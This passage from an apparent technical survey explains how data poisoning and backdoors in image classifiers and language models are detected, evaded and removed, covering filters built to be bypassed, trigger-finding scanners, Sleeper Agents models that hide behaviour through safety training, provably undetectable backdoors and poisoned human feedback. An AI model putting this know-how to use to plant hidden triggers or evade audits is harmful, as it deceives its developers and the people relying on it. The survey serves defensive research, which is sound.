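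Suppose 95 per cent of the images in a class are clean and 5 per cent are poisoned. Each group has a variance of 1 in every direction, and the two groups' averages are 12 units apart. The gap adds $0.05 \times 0.95 \times 12^2 = 6.84$ to the variance along the line between the averages, bringing it to 7.84. The variance in any direction at right angles to that line is only 1, so $v$ lies along the line. The overall average is 0.6 units from the clean average and 11.4 from the poisoned one, so clean images have an average score of about 1.4 and poisoned images about 131.

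In the 16 main tests, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled images containing a trigger to one CIFAR-10 class of 5,000 images. Before filtering, the backdoors succeeded 74 to 100 per cent of the time. Their method removed every poisoned image in nine tests and left 57 in the worst case. After retraining, the attack success rate was at most 0.8 percentage points above the rate at which a clean network made the same mistake. The same calculation did not work on raw pixels, so the method depends on training to strengthen the trigger's effect on the features.

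The defender has to guess the largest number of poisoned images that a class might contain. The method then removes one and a half times that number from every class, because the defender doesn't know which one the attacker chose. With a guess of 250, it would discard 375 images from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, or 3,750 in total, to remove at most 250 poisoned ones. In the tests, removing the extra images hardly changed accuracy on clean images.

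The main assumption is that poisoned items are far enough from clean ones. Tran and colleagues proved that their method can separate the two groups if the distance $\Delta$ between their averages satisfies

$$\Delta^2 \geq \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the most that either group varies in any direction and $\varepsilon$ is the poison rate. With $\sigma = 1$, the required distance is about 11 when 5 per cent of the class is poisoned and about 35 when 0.5 per cent is. Rarer poison therefore has to be more unusual for the guarantee to hold.

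Clean-label poison can fail to meet this condition. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) applied spectral signatures to a class containing 100 poisoned images with correct labels. The method flagged 135 images, but for most pairs of classes none of those was poisoned, and at best it caught almost half of the poisoned images. This was even though the researchers had limited the search to the poisoned class. They attribute the failure to the small separation between poisoned and clean images in feature space.

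Activation clustering looks for the same kind of gap by grouping the images of each class according to the activity they produce in the network's last hidden layer. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) reasons that clean and backdoored images should produce different activity, because the network recognises a clean bird by its features but labels a backdoored image "bird" because of the trigger. This method also failed against a clean-label attack on malware detectors in *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022), where the correctly labelled poisoned items were too similar to the clean ones for the clustering to separate them.

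Nearest-neighbour checks do better against some clean-label attacks. Feature collision places an image labelled "fish" among the dogs in feature space, so most of its neighbours have a different label. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) reports that such a check found nearly all the poisoned images from two clean-label attacks and removed only a small percentage of clean ones. This depends on comparing each image with a suitable number of neighbours. If the attacker has placed more poisoned images in one spot than the check looks at, a poisoned image's nearest neighbours can be other poisoned images with the same label, and the check can miss it.

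### Attacks designed to pass the filters

Most of these filters were tested against attacks that were not designed to evade them. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested attacks that were designed to evade filters. Their five filters removed examples that were far from their class average, far from their nearest neighbours, badly fitted by the model or outside the data's main directions of variation. None of the existing attacks they tried got past these filters.

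Their attacks got past all five filters. With 3 per cent poisoned data, a spam filter's error rate rose from 3 to 24 per cent, and a film-review classifier's rose from 12 to 29 per cent. The attacks exploit how each filter defines unusual data. A nearest-neighbour filter looks for isolated points, so it accepts a tight group of poisoned examples even if the group is far from everything else. Filters that measure distance from an average are harder to evade this way, but they accept everything within a certain distance, and the attacker can search that region for the most harmful examples.

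This was a severe test because the attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. The models were linear classifiers, which are much simpler than neural networks, and the attack aimed to increase errors in general rather than plant a backdoor. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that a human expert might still have noticed some of the poisoned examples. Still, the experiment shows that a filter's success against existing attacks is weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who knows about it.

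### Finding 250 documents in a billion

Even an accurate filter faces a problem of numbers in pretraining data. Suppose a corpus has a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a filter catches 90 per cent of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the clean ones. It finds 225 poisoned documents, misses 25 and flags about a million clean ones. If $\pi$ is the poison rate, $t$ the share of poisoned documents that the filter catches and $f$ the share of clean documents that it flags, the share of flagged documents that are poisoned is

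$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

which here is about one in 4,400. Checking every flagged document for one minute would take a single full-time reader around nine years.

The same filter would be very useful for a small fine-tuning set. If ten of 1,000 examples were poisoned, it would find nine, miss one and flag about one clean example. A person could check all the flagged examples in minutes.

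A developer of a pretraining corpus could delete everything the filter flags without checking it. This would remove only 0.1 per cent of the data, although the loss could matter if the filter often wrongly flagged one kind of text, such as medical notes. The 25 remaining poisoned documents would probably be too few for a simple backdoor, since even 100 did not work in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. An attacker would need to plant 2,500 documents to get 250 past the filter.

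The 90 per cent figure is the weak point in this calculation, because a developer can measure it only on known poison and the attacker may use a different kind. Methods that look for a group of outliers also get weaker as poison becomes rarer. At 250 poisoned documents in a billion, the method of Tran and colleagues is guaranteed to work only if clean and poisoned examples are about 4,900 standard deviations apart, though it might still work with a smaller gap.

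### Tracing a bad output back to the data

An auditor who has already seen a model misbehave can work backwards. Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular output. Many methods use influence functions, which score a training document $d$ for an output $q$ as

$$\tau(d, q) = \nabla L(q)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(d)$$

Here $\nabla L(q)$ and $\nabla L(d)$ are the gradients of the loss on the output and on the document, and $H$ describes how the gradients change with the weights. Without $H$, the score is the dot product used in gradient matching. A positive score means a training step on the document makes the output more likely.

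Attribution needs a suspicious output to trace, and an auditor looking for a backdoor does not have one until they find the trigger. Attribution is therefore better suited to investigating a known incident than to checking a dataset before release.

Methods for tracing a model's behaviour to its training examples have quickly become better at finding poisoned ones. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, fine-tuned three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 5,000 instructions, 250 of which planted a backdoor. They then gave each method a prompt that activated the backdoor and checked the 100 training examples it ranked highest. Random selection would find about five poisoned examples, and the six older methods found at most ten. The new method found nearly 100. It compares the model's internal activity on the prompt and on each training example, instead of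 gradients for every weight. On one of the models it took 22 minutes, compared with 20 hours for standard influence functions. But all the poisoned examples had the same fixed trigger as the test prompt, which may have made them easier to match than examples with a varied or subtle trigger.

Poisoning usually involves many examples that teach the same thing, which makes attribution harder. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. For a fact taught by $N$ documents, they measured what share of those documents a method ranked in its top $N$. With one document per fact, a well-known method called TRAK found about 90 per cent of them. With 50 documents per fact, it found less than 10 per cent. The most robust gradient-based method fell from 70 to 45 per cent,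 while a simple search for matching words did well throughout.

One cause is that the usual loss gives very little weight to words the model already predicts with confidence, even though these can be the words that taught the fact. The same effect makes an ordinary bird picture a poor carrier for a trigger. Most methods then average over the whole document, which further reduces the influence of these words. Yu and colleagues corrected for the low weighting and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document. In one test with 50 documents per fact, either change alone raised the share found from 1 per cent to 30 or 35 per cent, and both together raised it to 100 per cent. Across several methods, the gains were between 35 and 72 percentage points.

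In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) trace a concept, such as malice or flattery, to training examples. They represent the concept as a direction in the model's internal activity and score examples by their influence on it, so the auditor has to suspect a type of behaviour but does not need a specific answer that shows it. They tested this on models fine-tuned on four datasets that cause emergent misalignment. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining substantially reduced the unwanted trait. A simpler version, which only measures how strongly each example activates the concept, processed 1,000 examples in 57 seconds instead of about 20 minutes, with comparable results in many tests. Half of each dataset was harmful, so these experiments do not show whether the method can find a handful of poisoned examples among thousands.

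### Limiting the damage without finding the poison

A developer can also limit the effect of poisoned examples without identifying them. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a method in which the developer divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and combines the models' predictions by vote. The developer uses a hash of each example to assign it to a part, so adding or removing an example affects only one part and changes at most one vote.

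Suppose 100 models vote 70 to 30 for "dog" over "fish". Each changed vote takes one from "dog" and may give one to "fish". After 19 changes the vote is at worst 51 to 49, so no set of 19 added examples could have reversed the result. An altered example counts as two changes, because the original disappears from one part of the data and the new version may land in another, so the guarantee covers nine alterations. It holds regardless of how the examples look or how clever the attacker is. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the protection extends to backdoors, as long as the trigger has no effect on models trained without poison.

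The guarantees are strong for easy tasks and modest for harder ones. Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the test images against more than 500 added images on MNIST, 20 on a set of German traffic signs and nine on CIFAR-10. The clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10 used 75 to 500 poisoned images. Splitting the data into more parts would give more votes, but each model would learn from less data and make more mistakes.

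This trade-off is much worse for large language models. If 250 poisoned documents each landed in a different part of the training data, the winning answer would need a lead of at least 501 votes, so the developer would need at least 501 models even if they always agreed. Each would train on about a five-hundredth of the text. The total training text would stay the same, but every model would have to run for every user question.

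The simple voting argument also fails when models generate text, because each word depends on the words before it. If an attacker changes an early word, the models vote on the next one in a different context. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends the method to deal with this. It also adds a separate guarantee that an attacker cannot produce a particular harmful output, which is often easier to give than a guarantee that nothing will change. Suppose the votes for the next word are 60, 35 and 5, and only the last word would be harmful. An attacker could make the second word win by changing 13 votes, but would have to change 29 to make the harmful word win.

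In their experiments, Ghitu and Wicker could guarantee in over 90 per cent of cases that nine changes to the data would not produce the chosen harmful output, over stretches of more than 20 tokens. Dividing the data also cut the success rate of actual backdoor attacks from 40–48 per cent to below 6 per cent. They applied the method to fine-tuning and preference data, where the models can start from the same pretrained network, so it offers no protection if that network is already poisoned. They describe the time needed to produce an answer as an open challenge.

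### What audits of language-model data can catch

Some recent audits have found poison that simpler checks miss. *ProtegoFed* (2026) tested a method for federated instruction tuning, in which several organisations train a shared model without showing one another their data. The method found nearly all the poisoned examples, while an older one that clusters activity from the model's last layer missed most or all of them. In one of the harder tests, ProtegoFed found 99.1 per cent of the poisoned examples, but its combined accuracy score implies that about a third of the examples it flagged were clean. Losing those clean examples is acceptable if the developer has data to spare.

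An audit can also judge a dataset as a whole. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, studied companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. They gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 a set of tools and asked it to rate the risk of each fine-tuning job from 0 to 10. The jobs included eight attacks and five innocent jobs. All eight attacks had passed content moderation because each example seemed harmless. The table shows the share of audits of these attacks that scored above the alarm threshold.

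| What the auditor could do | Detection with 1% false alarms | Detection with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Question the models only | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Read the data only | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Read the data and question the models | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Use all tools, including safety tests adapted to the suspected attack | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Reading the training data was much more useful than questioning the models without seeing it, because it suggested what to test. In one case the auditor worked out a secret code from three examples, then used it to show that the fine-tuned model would answer harmful requests written in that code. Reading the data alone revealed little when only 1 per cent of the examples were hostile, or when the harmful trait came from subliminal learning.

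The false-alarm rates are rough because they come from 100 audits of only five innocent jobs. The rarity of hostile jobs is a problem here too. If one job in 1,000 were hostile, an auditor with these rates would raise about 18 false alarms for each hostile job it caught. That may still be manageable, because a company has far fewer fine-tuning jobs to check than a pretraining corpus has documents.

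### A dataset that passed every filter

*Phantom Transfer* provides the strongest evidence against relying on data audits. The paper describes fine-tuning datasets that made models favour a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, although the text appeared unrelated to it. It tested 11 defences that work on the data, including randomly removing examples for comparison.

Some of the defenders had far more help than a real defender would have. One filter, a language model, was given a full description of the attack, told its subject and which model had written the data, and shown examples of what to look for. Another compared word frequencies in the data with those in a clean version of the same dataset. A third was a classifier trained on labelled samples of the poison.

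None of the word-frequency or language-model filters flagged more than 6 per cent of the poisoned examples, about the same share as they flagged in clean data. The same types of filter had caught every poisoned example in a standard backdoor dataset, so poor filters alone don't explain the result. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named the chosen subject as its favourite after training on the data that remained after each defence. Models trained on clean data almost never named that subject.

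| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Language-model filter with a full description | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Every answer rewritten by another model | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Classifier trained on labelled poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

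Rewriting at least halved the effect for three of the four subjects, which is more than the paper's phrase "marginal reductions" suggests. But only one defence removed the preference completely, and only for one subject. Each figure comes from 50 questions, so differences of around ten points may be chance. In a later post, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that they "don't actually know what the poison is".

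The attacker in these tests had unusual control, because every example in the main datasets was poisoned. Spectral signatures and clustering could hardly have worked, since there was no clean majority for the poisoned examples to stand apart from. The attack's success depended on the share of examples that were poisoned, not the number. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 had about the same effect as one with 4,000 among 10,000. The threat therefore comes mainly from someone who supplies a large part of a fine-tuning set, and the result suggests that mixing in data from other suppliers would weaken the attack. The researchers did not test whether human reviewers would notice a pattern that the software missed.

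## Can poisoning be found or removed after training?

A developer who finds no poisoning in the training data can still examine the finished model. People who download a model may have no other option, because they seldom receive its training data.

Testing how a model behaves can reveal poisoning that has changed its ordinary behaviour. But a backdoored model behaves normally until the trigger appears, and the tester doesn't know the trigger. If the trigger is a phrase that turns up by chance in one of every ten million prompts, a test with 10,000 prompts has about a 0.1 per cent chance of including it. If the trigger is a common topic, testers will probably come across it, but they may not notice a slight slant in the answers. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, points out that a trigger can also be a particular set of tools, or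 something that builds up over several turns of a conversation. Testing a model in a chat window therefore can't establish how it will behave as part of an agent.

### Reconstructing a trigger

A tester can also search for the trigger, because a backdoor makes one small change have the same effect on almost any input. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) tested image classifiers this way in *Neural Cleanse*. For each label, they looked for the smallest patch that would make the classifier give that label to nearly every image. This takes a large patch if there is no backdoor, but if an attacker has trained the classifier to respond to a sticker with the label "speed limit", a patch no bigger than the sticker is enough.

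To find the patch for a label $y_t$, they solved

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\; \sum_x L\big(f((1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta),\; y_t\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

Here $x$ is a clean image, $\Delta$ holds the patch's colours, and $m$ sets how strongly the patch covers each pixel, from 0 to 1. The first term is small when the classifier $f$ outputs $y_t$, and the second, weighted by $\lambda$, is small when the patch is small. The search can start without a guess at the trigger because pixel values can change gradually in whichever direction lowers the total.

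They then checked whether any label needed an unusually small patch. If $s$ is the patch size for one label and MAD is the median distance of all the sizes from their median, the label's anomaly index is

$$\frac{|s - \text{median}|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

Suppose the median patch covers 100 pixels and the MAD is 10. A label whose patch covers only 15 pixels has an index of 85/14.8, or 5.7. Wang and colleagues flagged small patches with an index above 2.

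They tested six backdoored classifiers of digits, traffic signs and faces. All six had an index above 3, and the matching clean classifiers were all below 2. In four of the six, the method flagged only the label the attacker had chosen. In the fifth it also flagged one clean label, and in the sixth, a face classifier with 1,283 labels, it also flagged 23. For two of the classifiers, the reconstructed patch was much smaller than the real trigger and in a different place, but it still activated the backdoor.

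The method requires access to the model and a set of correctly labelled images. It also assumes that the trigger is small and works on images of every class, and Wang and colleagues note that an attacker might design a trigger that doesn't fit these assumptions. In the four classifiers they poisoned themselves, 10 to 20 per cent of the training images carried the trigger, a far larger share than in many later attacks.

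### A competition to find backdoors

Searching for triggers is harder in language models than in image classifiers. A classifier has a fixed list of labels that a search can check, but a chatbot can write any answer. Words also can't be changed gradually, as pixel values can.

A 2024 competition tested how well people could find backdoor triggers in language models (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024, *Competition Report*). The organisers trained five copies of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to refuse harmful requests, and planted a different trigger in each copy that made it comply. They poisoned 25 per cent of the preference data to make the backdoors strong. Entrants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens for each model that would bring out harmful answers to any request. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so there are more than $10^{22}$ possible strings of five tokens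 alone.

The entrants had help that a real defender would lack. They knew that every model had a backdoor and what the backdoor did, and they received a clean reward model to score how harmful the answers were. A month before the deadline, the organisers also gave hints about the form of the triggers.

The final score was the sum of the average rewards for the five models, so a lower score meant more harmful answers. It was 12.0 with no added string and −37.7 with the real triggers. The best of the 12 valid entries scored −33.4, covering 91 per cent of the distance between those two scores. The second and third entries covered 84 and 65 per cent, and five entries covered less than a quarter. The second-placed entrant found one trigger exactly and all but the last character of another. For one model, the winners found a string that worked better than the planted trigger and shared no tokens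 with it.

The top two entries relied on comparing the models. Each token has a list of numbers, called its embedding, that training adjusts. Tokens in a trigger appear unusually often in the poisoned data, so their embeddings should change more in that model than in models with other triggers. For four of the models, comparing embeddings reduced the winners' search from about 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62. With 62 candidates there are fewer than a billion strings of five tokens, and a guided search does not need to try them all. But Rando and colleagues think a real defender is unlikely to have several copies of the same model, each trained on differently poisoned data.

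### Scanning models that anyone can download

Later methods need less help. In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a scanner for open-weight models that needs only the model's files. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, observed that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples more strongly than their clean ones. The scanner therefore gets the model to reveal its own trigger:

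1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and collects the text that the model produces under 510 different settings.
2. It picks out fragments that recur in this text.
3. It scores each fragment by its effect on the model when placed before an ordinary question.
4. It tests the ten most suspicious fragments on 24 other questions.

The score in the third step has the form

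$$\text{score} = \gamma A + \delta H + \zeta D$$

where lower is more suspicious and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are fixed weights. $A$ measures how much the model connects the question with the fragment, which is little in a backdoored model because it processes the trigger almost separately. $H$ is mainly the entropy of the output, or how uncertain the next token is. With eight equally likely tokens the entropy is 3 bits, and with one certain token it is 0, so it falls when a trigger forces a fixed answer. $D$ is low when the fragment makes the model's usual answer unlikely.

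Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, 45 of which they had poisoned through fine-tuning. It detected 36 of the 41 that responded to the trigger with a fixed output, and five of the six that responded with insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flags 20 per cent of clean models would still have about a one in 18 chance of raising none in a sample that small.

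They also ran two scanners from 2025 on models with fixed responses. BAIT tries to reconstruct the planted response rather than the trigger. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks whether the model copies them too readily. This method requires knowing what behaviour to look for. The table shows the share of backdoored models that each method detected.

| Model | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
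|---|---|---|---|
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 42% | 83% |

Each row covers only six or 12 models. The comparison also comes from the developers of one of the three scanners, who found lower rates for the other two than the original papers reported.

The scanner does not have to find the exact trigger, which makes the search easier. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could produce the harmful behaviour. But some backdoors need a closer match than others, and Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train one to respond only to the intended trigger.

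The scanner is also limited by its last step, which checks only whether a fragment makes answers to unrelated questions similar or increases the rate of insecure code at least twofold. It could therefore find the right trigger and still pass a model whose backdoor did something else, such as favouring a company. In *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Microsoft says the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed responses and recommends using it as one of several defences.

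Triggers without fixed wording are another weak point. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional series. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the trigger. This tested the idea behind the scanner rather than the scanner itself, which uses a different prompt and many more settings. Comparing the model's internal activity with another model's did make the one relevant text stand out, but that requires a suitable second model.

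Some scanners check a model's whole vocabulary. *TokenScanner* (2026) does this for LoRA add-ons to image generators, and it raised no false alarms on 120 clean add-ons for each type of attack tested. This is much stronger evidence of a low false-alarm rate than a test on 13 clean models.

Khilar went further in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (November 2026), searching for triggers without running the model. The method ranks every token by a statistic calculated from the weights. For all 14 ordinary backdoors planted in two small language models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. But the scan found none of the 16 backdoors planted by an attacker who had trained the models to defeat it. Khilar measured the backdoor's success rate in eight of those models, and it was still 100 per cent. This attacker controlled the training procedure, so the result is weaker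 evidence about attackers who can only supply data.

### Watching the model's internal activity

A backdoor that can't be seen in a model's ordinary answers may still be detectable in its internal activity when a prompt contains the trigger. Matsuoka cites detectors, trained on the internal activity of deliberately backdoored models, that rated a triggered prompt as more suspicious than a normal one over 99 per cent of the time. Someone still has to present the trigger, so these detectors are more useful for monitoring a model in use than for ruling out a backdoor beforehand.

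Other studies show that detection depends heavily on knowing what to look for. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with about 1 and 8 billion parameters that changed from English to French or German after a known trigger. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many separate features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly, but switching off a feature that detected the trigger did not always stop the model from changing language.

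*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model that had learned a similar backdoor in pretraining. Detectors trained to recognise languages still classified the model's internal activity as English well into its later layers, although the model was about to write French. The signal travelled in a direction unrelated to the one that normally represents language, so a defender looking inside the model for signs of the planted behaviour would have missed it.

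### Removing a backdoor by further training

If a defender can reconstruct a trigger, they can train the model to ignore it. Wang and colleagues used reconstructed patches to repair image classifiers, either by removing the neurons that responded to the patch or by retraining the model to ignore it. They report that this did not harm ordinary performance. An older method did not use the trigger and instead removed neurons that were of little use for normal images, which quickly reduced the accuracy of their traffic-sign classifier.

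A developer who doesn't know the trigger can only hope that further training happens to remove the backdoor. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, made many researchers doubt that it would. They fine-tuned language models to behave well normally, but to repeat a hostile sentence or write insecure code when a trigger was present. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the behaviour could survive fine-tuning, RLHF and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train against it. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it looked safer in tests even though the backdoor still worked.

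Ordinary safety training data, like clean pretraining text, rarely contains the trigger. Adversarial training can make the backdoor harder to find. If a loose imitation of the trigger also activates the backdoor, the developer will find the imitation and train against it, which leaves the model responding only to the real trigger.

Later studies found that some backdoors are easier to remove, but these studies planted them differently. Hubinger and colleagues deliberately built models with a hidden behaviour and controlled the fine-tuning that installed it. Souly and colleagues planted simpler behaviours by mixing poisoned examples into other data, and found that clean training could weaken or almost eliminate them. How quickly a backdoor weakened at first did not predict how much of it would survive. One version of their language-switching backdoor initially weakened faster than another,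 but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. Because they had only three versions to compare, they drew no conclusion about the cause.

Researchers have since proposed ways to remove backdoors without knowing the trigger. One is latent adversarial training, which during training disturbs the model's internal activity instead of its prompts. Matsuoka reports that the method improved removal but does not guarantee it. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes planting a known backdoor, then using the internal mechanisms it shares with an unknown one to remove both.

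The results of all these methods are hard to verify in practice. Researchers can test whether removal worked because they planted the backdoor and know its trigger. A developer who does not know the trigger will see normal behaviour before and after the treatment, whether or not it worked.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tools may not solve this, because some backdoors are provably undetectable if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a dishonest firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few small details, such as the last digits of the amount.

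They define "undetectable" by what an auditing program $A$ can achieve. Let $h$ be an honestly trained classifier, $\tilde h$ a backdoored one, and $A = 1$ mean that the program raises an alarm. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every program that runs in a feasible amount of time,

$$\big|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1] - \Pr[A(h)=1]\big| \le \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is so small that it makes no practical difference. A program that flags 5 per cent of honest classifiers will also flag almost exactly 5 per cent of backdoored ones, so its alarms are worthless.

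One of their backdoors works in any classifier and relies on digital signatures, codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The firm adds a check to the classifier. This check treats part of each input as a possible signature for the rest, and changes the classifier's answer if the signature is valid. An auditor without the key cannot feasibly find an input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. But an auditor who can read the weights might notice the added check.

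The other backdoor stays hidden even from an auditor who has the weights and the training data. The firm uses the agreed data and training method, and tampers only with the random numbers used to start training. Distinguishing the tampered numbers from untampered ones would require solving problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible. The proof covers simple networks with one hidden layer, not large language models.

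Further training may not undo such a firm's tampering either. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the firm can rebuild any network, with a modest increase in size, so that slightly changing any one weight has no effect on the output. Standard training adjusts each weight according to how a slight change in it would affect the loss. In the rebuilt network that effect is always zero, so no amount of standard training changes the network.

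The attacker in these theorems is the person who trains the model. Someone who only supplies data can influence what the model learns when the developer trains it, but cannot choose the random numbers, insert a signature check or rebuild the network. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that backdoors planted through data would probably be detectable, because spectral signatures can find some of them. They do not prove this, however, and spectral signatures have failed against some clean-label attacks. The theorems therefore leave open whether an outsider could plant an undetectable backdoor through data alone.

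A customer could rule out the tampering by supplying the random numbers and demanding a mathematical proof that the firm followed the agreed training procedure. This would not protect against an outsider's poisoned examples, because an honest firm could follow the procedure correctly and still train on them.

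## How can human feedback be used to plant behaviour?

Someone who rates a chatbot's answers can change what it learns without writing any of those answers, whereas an attacker who poisons web pages or fine-tuning examples has to supply the text the model learns from.

Developers often know little about the people who provide this feedback. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, note that a model's owner usually doesn't know where all of its preference data came from. Some products also learn from their users. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a social chatbot whose developers trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation or give an answer a thumbs-up. The developers then used those predictions to choose answers for further training.

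Honest raters also disagree so often that a false vote doesn't stand out. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) used a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 comparisons, in which raters had picked the less harmful of two answers. A reward model trained on it matched the raters' choices on only 73 per cent of new comparisons, which was about as good as the best published results. A developer who discarded every vote that didn't match such a model's prediction would lose about a quarter of the honest ones. Harmful text isn't evidence of poisoning either, because the dataset has to contain harmful answers for the model to learn that people reject them.

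### How one vote affects many answers

A reward model gives each answer to a prompt $x$ a score $r$, and its training assumes that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,A)-r(x,B))}}$$

The probability of a vote for A over B is the logistic function of A's score minus B's. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability is 0.73. With equal scores it is 0.5, and with a difference of 3 it is 0.95. Training adjusts the reward model until the recorded votes are as probable as possible.

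Suppose 100 people compare the same two answers and 80 choose A. The difference in score that best fits their votes is $\log(80/20)$, or 1.39. If an attacker adds 30 votes for B, the difference falls to $\log(80/50)$, or 0.47. If the attacker adds 60 votes instead of 30, it falls to zero.

In practice, a pair of answers may get only one vote, and the reward model must also score answers that nobody has rated. It learns which features go with approval, so a vote on one answer changes the scores of many others. RLHF depends on this because people can't rate every possible answer, but a false pattern can spread the same way. If the attacker's votes all involve a trigger that honest raters never use, no honest vote directly contradicts them. In the Anthropic dataset, the person who wrote each prompt also chose the better answer, so a dishonest rater could have supplied both the trigger and the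 false votes.

### Paid raters

Rando and Tramèr simulated a paid rater who wanted a chatbot to comply with any harmful request that contained a trigger. In a randomly chosen share of the comparisons, they added the trigger to the prompt and swapped the preferred and rejected answers. They then trained reward models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and measured how often each gave the safer answer the higher score.

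| Poison rate | 7 billion, no trigger | 7 billion, trigger | 13 billion, no trigger | 13 billion, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

Poisoning 0.5 per cent of the comparisons (about 210) cut accuracy with the trigger from 75 to 44 per cent, averaged over the two sizes. An accuracy below 50 per cent means that the reward model usually scored the more harmful answer higher. At a poison rate of 5 per cent, accuracy with the trigger was close to the 25 per cent or so expected of a model that reversed all its normal judgements. Accuracy without the trigger hardly changed.

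The chatbot itself was much harder to poison. Rando and Tramèr trained chatbots against the poisoned reward models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning method. PPO looks for the chatbot $\pi$ that maximises

$$\text{average reward} - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}})$$

The second term penalises the chatbot more as its answers move further from those of the model it started as, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The researchers gave the trained chatbots 224 test prompts with and without the trigger, and a clean reward model scored the answers. The backdoor appeared only when at least 5 per cent of the comparisons (about 2,100) were poisoned, and it was stronger at 10 per cent. The threshold was the same for chatbots with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

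One reason for the difference is that the attacker has less control in this stage. A dishonest rater can mislabel the answers used to train the reward model, but the chatbot now writes new answers and the reward model judges them. Training can reinforce a harmful answer only if the chatbot writes it. Suppose the chatbot gives a harmful answer to a triggered prompt with probability $q = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is its inclination to do so, and otherwise gives a safe one. If the reward model scores the harmful answer higher by $g$, the average reward rises with $s$ at a rate of

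$$q(1-q)\,g$$

With $g = 2$, this is 0.42 if the chatbot gives harmful answers 30 per cent of the time, but only 0.002 if it gives them 0.1 per cent of the time. A poisoned reward model can therefore strongly favour harmful answers and still have little effect on a chatbot that almost never writes one.

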